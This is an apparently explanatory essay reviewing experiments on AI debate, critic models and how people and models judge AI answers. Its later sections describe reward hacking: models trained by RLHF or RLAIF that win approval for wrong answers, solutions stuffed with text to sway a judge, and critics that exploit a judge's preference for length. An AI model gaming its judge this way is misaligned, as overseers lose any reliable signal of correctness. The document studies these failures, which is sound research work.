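| Mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

This comparison is direct, and debate's 10-point advantage was statistically significant overall. Among sceptics alone, the advantage was 4.7 points and could be due to chance. Each judge contributed many sessions, so the 896 sessions provide less evidence than 896 independent ones would.

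Before the debates, the sceptics were almost as accurate as everyone else. General scepticism about Covid-19 was evidently a poor predictor of whether a person would get a particular claim wrong, whereas a false general belief about supersonic aircraft or quantum computers made a wrong answer much more likely. Rahman and colleagues therefore tested debate on people who had strong opinions but were not much more likely than others to be wrong about the claims. Only a third of the judges who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer changed it after a debate.

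Judges' stated probabilities were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone states and what turns out to be true. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they would have scored better by always saying 50%.

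Both experiments also reveal what a change of mind is worth. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Experiment | People or sessions with a changed answer | Changed to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 83 of 324 | 58 (70%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 34 of 80 | 16 (47%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 117 of 448 | 74 (63%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 164 of 448 | 79 (48%) |

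When people changed their answer after a debate, the change was usually correct. After a consultancy, it was correct about half the time. An ordinary chatbot is usually right more often than these consultants, so the consultancy figures don't apply directly to everyday use, but a lone adviser may well sway people as easily there as in the experiments. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, judges who began with the right answer abandoned it in about half of the sessions in which the consultant argued against it.

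### When the judge already knows the model's answer

In all these experiments the researchers told the models which side to take. A real user will often have asked the chatbot already, and knowing its answer may create a prior belief that a debate then has to overcome. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with questions on medicine, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks.

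In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions before and after talking to GPT-3.5. They knew the model was usually but not always right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Half of the participants also read an argument for each answer before the conversation, much like a one-round debate.

Participants who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, and the rest were right 69% of the time. Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. Overall, participants did significantly worse than the model, which was right 75% of the time when asked directly, so they would have been right more often if they had accepted its answers.

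The arguments did help on the questions the model had got wrong, though this comparison was unplanned. Kenton and colleagues had seen the same pattern with model judges. Across both groups, people reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model changed its answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Asking for both sides may therefore be worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm, even if it doesn't improve the overall score.

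The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received a model-written list of things to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think that people took support for any part of the answer as support for its conclusion. That fits the results, but ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer were also right 73% of the time, so an amateur's web search may just lead to the wrong answer on some of the questions. The two best of those ten outscored all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answer, though a group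 of ten is too small to support firm conclusions.

### Swaying a judge with style

Other things besides prior beliefs can pull a judge away from the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. Both debaters were models that had the full story and were told not to invent facts.

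In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways: making them longer, adding professional jargon, adding logical fallacies, or exploiting people's tendency to cling to the first thing they hear. They left the opponent's text unchanged. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

The rewriting moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so it isn't clear which of them work. Liu and colleagues also kept only the rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six model judges, so the average excludes rewrites that swayed none of them. Still, 8.6 points is nearly as large as the benefit people got from reading a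 debate.

The opponent could not expose these tricks because its replies came from the original debate, before the wording was changed. An opponent that could answer the manipulated text might have protected the judge better.

### Votes and discussions among readers

If one reader is right 59% of the time, several together might do better. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's majority vote. The participants had never met and had already given their answers, so this was a reanalysis of existing data.

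Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The 65.3% is the highest accuracy in the paper for human judges, but it beat the plain majority by just two groups out of 72.

The arithmetic of voting explains most of this. If three people judge independently and each has a probability *p* of being right, the majority is right with probability

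*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second covers the three ways exactly two can be right. With *p* at 58.6%, the majority is right about 63% of the time, very close to what happened. With *p* at 44%, roughly where people with a false general belief ended up, the majority is right only 41% of the time. Voting amplifies whichever side is already more common. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86.1% of the time in groups where most members had started with the true general belief, compared with 44.4% where most had started with the false one.

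Discussion did not measurably improve people's accuracy. After reading a debate, 127 people joined small online discussions of three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Another 105 people discussed the question with two language models that argued for opposite answers, and their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. In both experiments people became about five points more confident, so a reader who feels surer after talking to friends about a debate has probably not become more accurate.

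### Models as judges

Someone with no time to read a debate could ask another model to judge it, though this had mixed results in Carro and colleagues' experiments. The figures below are for models that judged the same kinds of debate without being told to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
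| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's large decline were significant. All eight models began well ahead of the human judges, presumably because their training data covered Concorde and the other topics. A debate could therefore add little useful information and might lead the models to abandon correct answers.

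The small models at the bottom of the table also tended to pick whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side went first and 42.4% when it went second. Showing a judge the debate in both orders is an easy way to catch this, because a verdict that depends on the order will change.

The researchers also told some models to hold a false general belief. A debate then made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse, from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. It's doubtful how much we can learn about real beliefs from this, because the instructions asked the models both to answer from the assigned view and to drop it if the arguments were good enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how each model handled that conflict. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, they compared debate directly with consultancy and found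 no significant difference.

Giving a model a persona with beliefs doesn't always make it a worse judge. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and Covid-19 views of their human participants. When the debaters also knew these details, GPT-4o judged correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the participants and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

Panels of models had a different weakness, a tendency to conform. Carro and colleagues set up groups of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave a narrow majority one general belief and the rest another, and had them read and discuss a debate. In groups of three, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. With seven judges, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. This gap did not remain significant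 after correction for multiple tests. But when the group had to reach agreement, judges in the minority changed sides 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the majority.

Requiring agreement also lowered accuracy. In groups where most judges had the true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% after the debate to 81.9% after the discussion. Part of that fall may come from the scoring, because a group that failed to agree counted as wrong.

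Mixed panels, in which five different models played people of different backgrounds, did better. Minorities that were wrong gave way more often than minorities that were right, and groups of seven improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion. The researchers varied the models and the backgrounds together, so they can't tell which helped.

### After reading a debate

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports that models given a choice of sides tend to defend the position that suits the judge described to them, even when they favour the other one. A user who wants a fair debate should therefore assign the sides and keep their own opinion out of the prompt. It also makes sense to ask for both cases before asking the model which answer it prefers, because Recchia and colleagues' participants found it so hard to disregard an answer they had already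 seen.

Length and jargon can sway a user who picks a winner as soon as the debate ends, so it is better to first find the factual claim on which the two sides disagree and look it up. In the supersonic debate, the two sides disagree about whether an airliner ever carried paying passengers faster than sound, and a search for Concorde settles that in a minute. The participants weren't allowed to search, so a real user should be able to beat their 59% on questions of that kind. The user should look for evidence that their current answer is wrong. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had 20 minutes per question and still became more confident in wrong answers.

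Many questions have no such fact, or none that a non-expert could recognise. The reader is then in a similar position to the people in these experiments. Their results suggest that if a debate has changed the reader's mind, the new answer is more likely right than wrong, by about two to one. If the reader has kept the same answer but become more confident, the added confidence is weak evidence that the answer is right, because people who kept a false belief also became more confident. Even judges who put their confidence at 85 or more were wrong a quarter of the time, which is too often for a decision about surgery or a lawsuit.

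## A second model that criticises the first model's answer

In a debate with assigned sides, at least one model has to defend a wrong answer. Someone who already has a chatbot's answer and only wants to know whether to believe it can use a simpler arrangement. A second model, the critic, reads the answer and says whether it agrees and why, and the user then decides whether to accept the answer. Because the critic doesn't have to object, its agreement is also some evidence that the answer is right, provided it doesn't agree with everything.

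Elasky and colleagues call this proposer-critic debate, where the proposer is the model that answers. Their judges were models, so we can't tell from the experiment how people would do, but it gives a fairly clear picture of when a judge benefits from a critic.

### Five pairs of models

In each pair, the stronger model wrote the answers and, in a separate role, criticised them, while the weaker model judged. Three pairs worked on 976 problems from programming contests, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. Two pairs worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid, where every cell has to be right.

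The comparison condition had no critic, and the answering model defended its own answer over two rounds. This is fairer than the consultancies described earlier, because the model defended a wrong answer only when it had made the mistake itself, in roughly 26% to 40% of cases.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge who accepts everything. To calculate it, take the answers the judge accepted and work out what share of them were right (precision) and what share of all the right answers they include (recall). F1 combines the two and is low if either is low:

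F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Then do the same for the wrong answers, using the ones the judge rejected. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

The two users described earlier each judged 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and each made 80 correct decisions. The one who accepted everything has an F1 of 0.89 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, so her macro-F1 is 0.44. The sceptic, who rejected 10 right answers and 10 wrong ones, has F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.50, for a macro-F1 of 0.69.

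The table shows the gain in macro-F1, in hundredths, from adding a critic. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts that included a conclusion the judge reached independently.

| Answering model and critic | Judge | Task | Gain | Own checking, no critic | Own checking, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
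| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The first figure depends partly on the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the judge did better without a critic than it had before, and the gain from adding one shrank to 7.3.

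In the published counts for the first pair, the judge accepted about 95% of right answers with or without a critic. It accepted about 61% of wrong answers without a critic and about 33% with one. Adding the critic therefore raises the rough likelihood ratio (the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones) from about 1.6 to 2.9, and the chance that an accepted answer is right from 81% to 89%.

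### When a critic is useful

The two conditions mentioned earlier are that the critic tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does alone, and that the judge checks the critic's objections. They come from comparing the three successful pairs with the other two.

One of the programming problems was to build a tree of connected points whose branch sizes add up to a requested total. With three points the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposed program would accept a request for 3 or 4. Without a critic, the judge re-ran the examples printed in the problem, saw that they passed and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the minimum total, the judge worked through a three-point case that neither side had tried and rejected the program.

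On the two pairs with no gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic. Both conditions failed on the same pairs, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The judge's own checking may not have been essential either. On the three successful pairs, the judges finished within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a judge that copied the critic's verdicts would have done about as well. Elasky and colleagues describe the two conditions as a hypothesis supported by five pairs, and don't claim that it carries over to tasks where no program can verify the answer.

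Leaving out all the replies, so that the judge saw only the answer and the critic's first statement, made no measurable difference. On the successful pairs the verdicts were the same in 94% to 99% of cases, so someone using two chatbots has little reason to carry objections back and forth between them. Whether the replies are useful for training models is a separate question. Replacing the judge in the first pair with the stronger Qwen model reduced the critic's contribution from 14.0 points to 3.3, because that judge needed less help. A non-expert needs more help, so they should have a lot to gain from a critic if they can make use of its criticism.

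### Can a layperson check the objection?

A non-expert will usually meet the condition about the critic, since a good model is probably better than they are at spotting wrong answers in a field they don't know. The condition about checking is much harder to meet, and whether they can meet it depends on the objection.

In one of the programming problems, a program had to calculate how many points on a grid to block for a given number *n*. The submitted program started with 1, doubled it until it reached *n*, and printed four times the result. The critic objected that it failed when *n* is 0, where the correct answer is 1 because only the origin needs blocking. Someone who has never written a program can check this by entering 0 and seeing that the program prints 4. The critic wrongly claimed it would print 0, but 4 is also incorrect. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, didn't run this check. It drew up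 a table of test cases, wrongly assumed the program had a special rule for 0, and dismissed the objection with 99% confidence.

Another problem concerned a tournament, and this time the program was correct. The critic traced through it and concluded that it would print −1 instead of the correct output, 3, because the critic had skipped a line that reduces a running count after each step. When the answering model pointed out the skipped line, the critic repeated the same faulty trace. A layperson reading this exchange would see two confident accounts of the code and have no way to choose between them.

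They could still run the program and see whether it printed 3, but answers outside programming often can't be checked that way. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in scientific papers to see which ones AI reviewers would catch. One kind was a set of percentages that add up to more than 100, which anyone with a calculator can confirm. Another was a wrong sign on a minor term in an equation, which someone has to redo the derivation to confirm.

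People often miss flaws even when spotting them takes no expertise. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find faults in a model's data analyses, warning them that mistakes were common and offering a bonus to the three best. One task asked how sales would change if the price were optimised between $800 and $1,200, but the model had tested only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed. In a second survey, eight out of nine people noticed when the explanation was split into clearly separated steps. When each step also came with two alternative methods, as a critic might suggest, only four out of nine did. These groups are tiny, and on some other tasks people found more flaws when they had the alternatives, but participants found the technical alternatives hard to assess.

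What the critic shows people also matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people recruited online check the facts in sentences written by Gemini, with a fact-checking model to help them. On the 280 sentences where that model was least sure, the majority verdict of people working alone was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model. Showing people the model's search results and quotations made them more accurate, though even this evidence stopped helping as they became more practised. Showing its explanation, verdict and confidence led people to rely on it too much. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly found that seeing a model's two candidate answers to difficult questions helped people when the model was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong.

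Expertise helps less than one would hope in judging a model's answers. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and disputed 10% of the correct assessments, so they were only about 1.6 times as likely to approve a correct assessment as a flawed one. They also rarely revised their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the system.

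A non-expert can check some objections, and has some control over which kind they get. Elasky and colleagues recommend that critics give the smallest counterexample they can find and name the premise that would change the verdict. A user can likewise ask the critic for something to check, such as a fact to look up, a sum to redo or a case to try, without an overall verdict. If the critic can't supply this, the user has only its word, and how far to trust that depends on how often this critic is wrong.

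### The same conversation, a fresh one or another model

The easiest way to get an answer criticised is to ask the chatbot that gave it, which is called self-critique. The main weakness is that models are too lenient on their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when the same text comes from someone else. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without built-in reasoning, according to the summary in *Cross-Context Review* (2026). *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate incorrect code too favourably when they wrote it, and that giving them more room to reason doesn't reliably help. The bias was modest and less consistent on open-ended questions, which are closer to what most people ask.

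An obvious remedy is to paste the answer into a new conversation or a different chatbot. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared these options using 30 Korean texts written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function. Claude reviewed the texts in the original conversation and in a fresh one, and three models from other companies also reviewed them. The reviewers in this table saw only the text, except in the original conversation.

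| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Flags that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude, same conversation, asked again | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude, fresh conversation | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |

Moving to a fresh conversation made surprisingly little difference. When Song combined both columns into an F1 score, the only significant difference from the fresh conversation was that Claude did worse when asked a second time. The second request was to concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned, so Claude may have left out errors it had already reported. Even so, the result doesn't suggest that repeatedly asking "are you sure?" helps.

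Different reviewers found different errors. One fresh-conversation review and one review by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, significantly more than the 42.7% found by two fresh-conversation reviews. This gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair (76 against 82 out of 145). Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the mixed pair's total only to 58.0%.

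On the tutorials, every outside reviewer had a higher F1 score than Claude in any of its roles, but on code, Claude in a fresh conversation scored higher than they did. Song didn't test these differences for significance. If they are real, an outside reviewer is the better choice for checking the prose answers that non-experts usually get.

The experiment has serious weaknesses, most of which Song reports. It was published in a single-author preprint without peer review. Song discarded one set of same-conversation reviews because most of the text appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, and the remaining reviews by Claude can't be checked against its raw output. A program matched flags to planted errors by comparing locations and keywords. The keywords came from Korean descriptions, but in one run 20 of the 30 fresh-conversation reviews were in English, so the program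 may have undercounted the errors those reviews found.

The choice of critic and its instructions have clearer effects. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models a one-sentence request to write a referee report on each of 15 astrophysics papers containing planted errors. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With 978 lines of detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 did about the same (61.3%), but Claude rose to 53.3% and Gemini to 37.3%. A user who types "check this" into an unfamiliar chatbot could therefore get a thorough review or almost none, and would struggle to tell which from a short list of complaints.

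### Missed faults and invented ones

A critic can approve a wrong answer or object to a right one. The rates below follow from the shares that Elasky and colleagues published.

| Critic | Task | Wrong answers it approved | Right answers it objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | puzzles | 22% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | puzzles | 51% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | programming | 27% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | programming | 53% | 4% |
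| Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 37% | 16% |

Missing a fault was the more common error, relative to the number of chances to make each kind. Elasky and colleagues found that critics who approved wrong answers had usually accepted the answering model's interpretation of the problem and checked the work against that interpretation. In a pilot with mathematics questions, the answering model misread a puzzle about sharing candies among 25 students and answered 300. The critic confirmed the logic and arithmetic, but the official answer was different. A user can guard against this by asking the critic to interpret the original question before it reads the answer, though these experiments didn't test that approach.

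Invented faults were rarer, and much rarer on puzzles than on programs. Elasky and colleagues suggest that an invented rule for a puzzle soon contradicts the worked examples, whereas an invented walk-through of code looks plausible to anyone who doesn't run it. By that reasoning, an invented objection to a legal or medical argument should also be easy to believe, but they did not test such arguments.

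Zubeldia and colleagues measured how often the reviewers invented faults by giving them clean copies of the same kinds of paper. For most systems, under 10% of flags were clearly false, but the rate varied widely with the kind of objection. Only 3% of flags about general matters, such as contradictions between sections, were false, compared with 30% of the mathematical flags on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers. Some of the 67% may be due to errors in the checking, since the researchers used a module of their own reviewing system to judge whether mathematical flags were true. Even so, a non-expert can check a contradiction by reading two passages but can't check the mathematical objections, which are more likely to be false.

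Song's reviewers raised many more doubtful flags. About seven in ten matched no planted error, though some may have pointed to real defects that nobody had planted. When the reviewers checked analyses of 12 news articles, only 13% to 16% of their flags matched errors identified by PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation. Labels such as "major" and "critical" were little help in deciding which flags to take seriously, because the outside models attached one of those two labels to 70% of the flags that matched a planted error and to 55% of those that did not.

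Of the false flags, 136 appear to be claims by an outside reviewer that a feature or tool did not exist. The reviewer's training text may not have covered these features or tools. A user who is told, for instance, that a cited law or drug does not exist can at least settle that point with a quick search.

Older models could be much worse. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) reports how often models found fault with a correct database query. DeepSeek-R1 70B did so in 47% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a third, o1-preview in 7% and o3-mini in none. The differences between the models were not statistically significant, so the ranking means little, but the first two figures are a reason not to assume that a critic's objection points to a real error.

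A critic's objections are also less reliable when the first model is wrong less often. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, wrong answers were common, and about 85% of the answers that Qwen3.5-122B objected to were wrong. Suppose the same critic reviewed 1,000 answers of which only 100 were wrong. At the rates in the table, it would object to about 73 of the wrong answers and 43 of the 900 right ones, so about 63% of its objections would be justified. The smaller Qwen3.5-35B would object to about 63 of the wrong answers and 148 of the right ones, so about 30% of its objections would be justified.

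The critic's approval would be more useful in this case. Of the answers Qwen3.5-122B accepted, about 97% would be right, up from 90% before the review. So when the first model is usually right, a user should check an answer the critic objects to before rejecting it.

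## Training models through debate

A critic can also be used during training, to improve a model's answers before any user sees them. This was the purpose of the original 2018 debate proposal, although most later experiments used debate only to check finished answers. But training may also be part of why wrong answers are so convincing.

### How training can reward a convincing mistake

After a language model has learned from existing text, developers usually improve it with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people or from a model that imitates their ratings. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model judges the answers. For some mathematics and programming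 tasks, a program can compare the answer with a known solution.

Human and model judges can only reward answers that look right to them. If they make predictable mistakes, training will favour answers that cause those mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the reward rises but the quality it was supposed to measure does not.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people. Their experiment is now dated because it used small models from 2023. They trained one model to answer questions about the QuALITY stories and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story available. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run.

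| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, a model imitating earlier judges of story questions | 6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, a model imitating chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the human evaluator had written but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version.

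Other researchers widely cited the result as evidence about ordinary RLHF, but part of it has not held up. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-ran the version that used stories and chatbot users' preferences. They found that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the model giving the rewards never saw the story. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly and can only learn to sound convincing.

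They then gave both models the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking didn't return, so the missing text can't fully explain the reward hacking. They tested only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human evaluation.

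In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the re-analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues say that cutting long texts is common practice. They also say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long source. The critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result, although about 30% of the programming problems were also cut short.

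The story results therefore provide little evidence about careful RLHF with well-informed raters. They may be more relevant to training on user ratings, because non-experts who give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up often can't tell whether it is right either. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in real products.

Model judges, too, can accept more answers as training goes on without the answers getting better. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, using the model's own judgments of its answers instead of an answer key. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed near 20%. The judge accepted about 96% of right answers throughout, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. At the start, it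 was about 1.5 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. By the end, it was only 1.07 times as likely, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was right.

Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by limiting how much the model could reason. When the model could reason and started from 84% accuracy, the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only about 9 percentage points. The gap can never be larger than the share of answers that are wrong, so reward hacking can widen it most on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

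The resulting errors can look ordinary. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) describes a word problem in which Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The trained model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A judge several times its size accepted the answer.

### How a debate becomes a reward

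Debate training adds an opponent whose reward depends on the judge noticing such errors. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind experiment, one round works like this:

1. The model receives a mathematics problem. It reasons privately, then writes a solution for the judge to read.
2. A second copy of the same model, with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
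3. A weaker model, the judge, reads the problem, the solution and the critique. It decides eight times, independently, whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six verdicts favour the solver, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. The training program adjusts the model in both roles, and the process repeats with new problems. The judge never changes.

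*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had earlier trained debaters on questions about stories. It assigned each debater an answer, and half of these answers were wrong. Kenton and colleagues let the solver give any answer, because they want to improve the answers themselves.

In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that a released model would keep only the solver's first answer, so users would never see the critique. For that reason, Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't mind if the critic lies during training, as long as its attacks push the solver towards correct answers.

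A critic trained this way differs from the untrained ones described earlier, whose agreement was evidence that an answer was right, because it loses reward when it agrees successfully. Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to look for the strongest evidence against every solution. By the end of training, both kinds were attacking almost every solution.

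### Keeping the judge reliable

Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems resembled those in a difficult American school competition. The judge got 66.7% of the held-out problems right when it solved them itself. The model in training started slightly below that score but soon exceeded it.

They compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, where the judge sees only the solution. They also trained a model with the correct answers as its reward, as an approximate upper limit. In the other runs, they used the correct answers only for measurement.

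To detect reward hacking, they tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the right answers it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.63. After more training, 70 are still right, but the judge now accepts 69 of them and 25 of the wrong ones. The solver's reward has gone up, since the judge accepts 94 answers instead of 75, but the MCC has fallen to 0.29. (The likelihood ratio of an acceptance has dropped from 2.8 to 1.2.)

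This is roughly what happened under ordinary RLAIF. The reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily. Accuracy on problems outside the training set rose to a peak and then declined. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained text aimed at influencing the judge instead of solving the problem. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

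With debate, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they concede that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also had only three RLAIF runs, four debate runs and one run with the correct answers.

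More usefully, accuracy didn't collapse during debate training. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop an RLAIF run. Stopping late does less harm in a debate run, though accuracy takes longer to peak.

Elasky and colleagues had found that replies to the critic made no difference when finished answers were being checked. In additional experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that a reply from the solver did help in training, but only when they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. With the reply, training with the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no reply.

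They also told the solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and the solver ended up about as accurate as usual. When they used only a fifth of the training problems, the results suggested that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. They suggest this may be because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical knowledge is more specific to the problem. If that is true outside mathematics, a model could become persuasive in a field faster than it becomes reliable.

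The critic's behaviour was the weakest part of the result. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words. They think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them, but acknowledge that a word limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

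In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. It learned this slowly, but it learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when they rewarded it for that instead. Being able to identify a wrong answer evidently doesn't make it easy to convince a weaker judge that the answer is wrong.

### Higher accuracy with a less reliable judge

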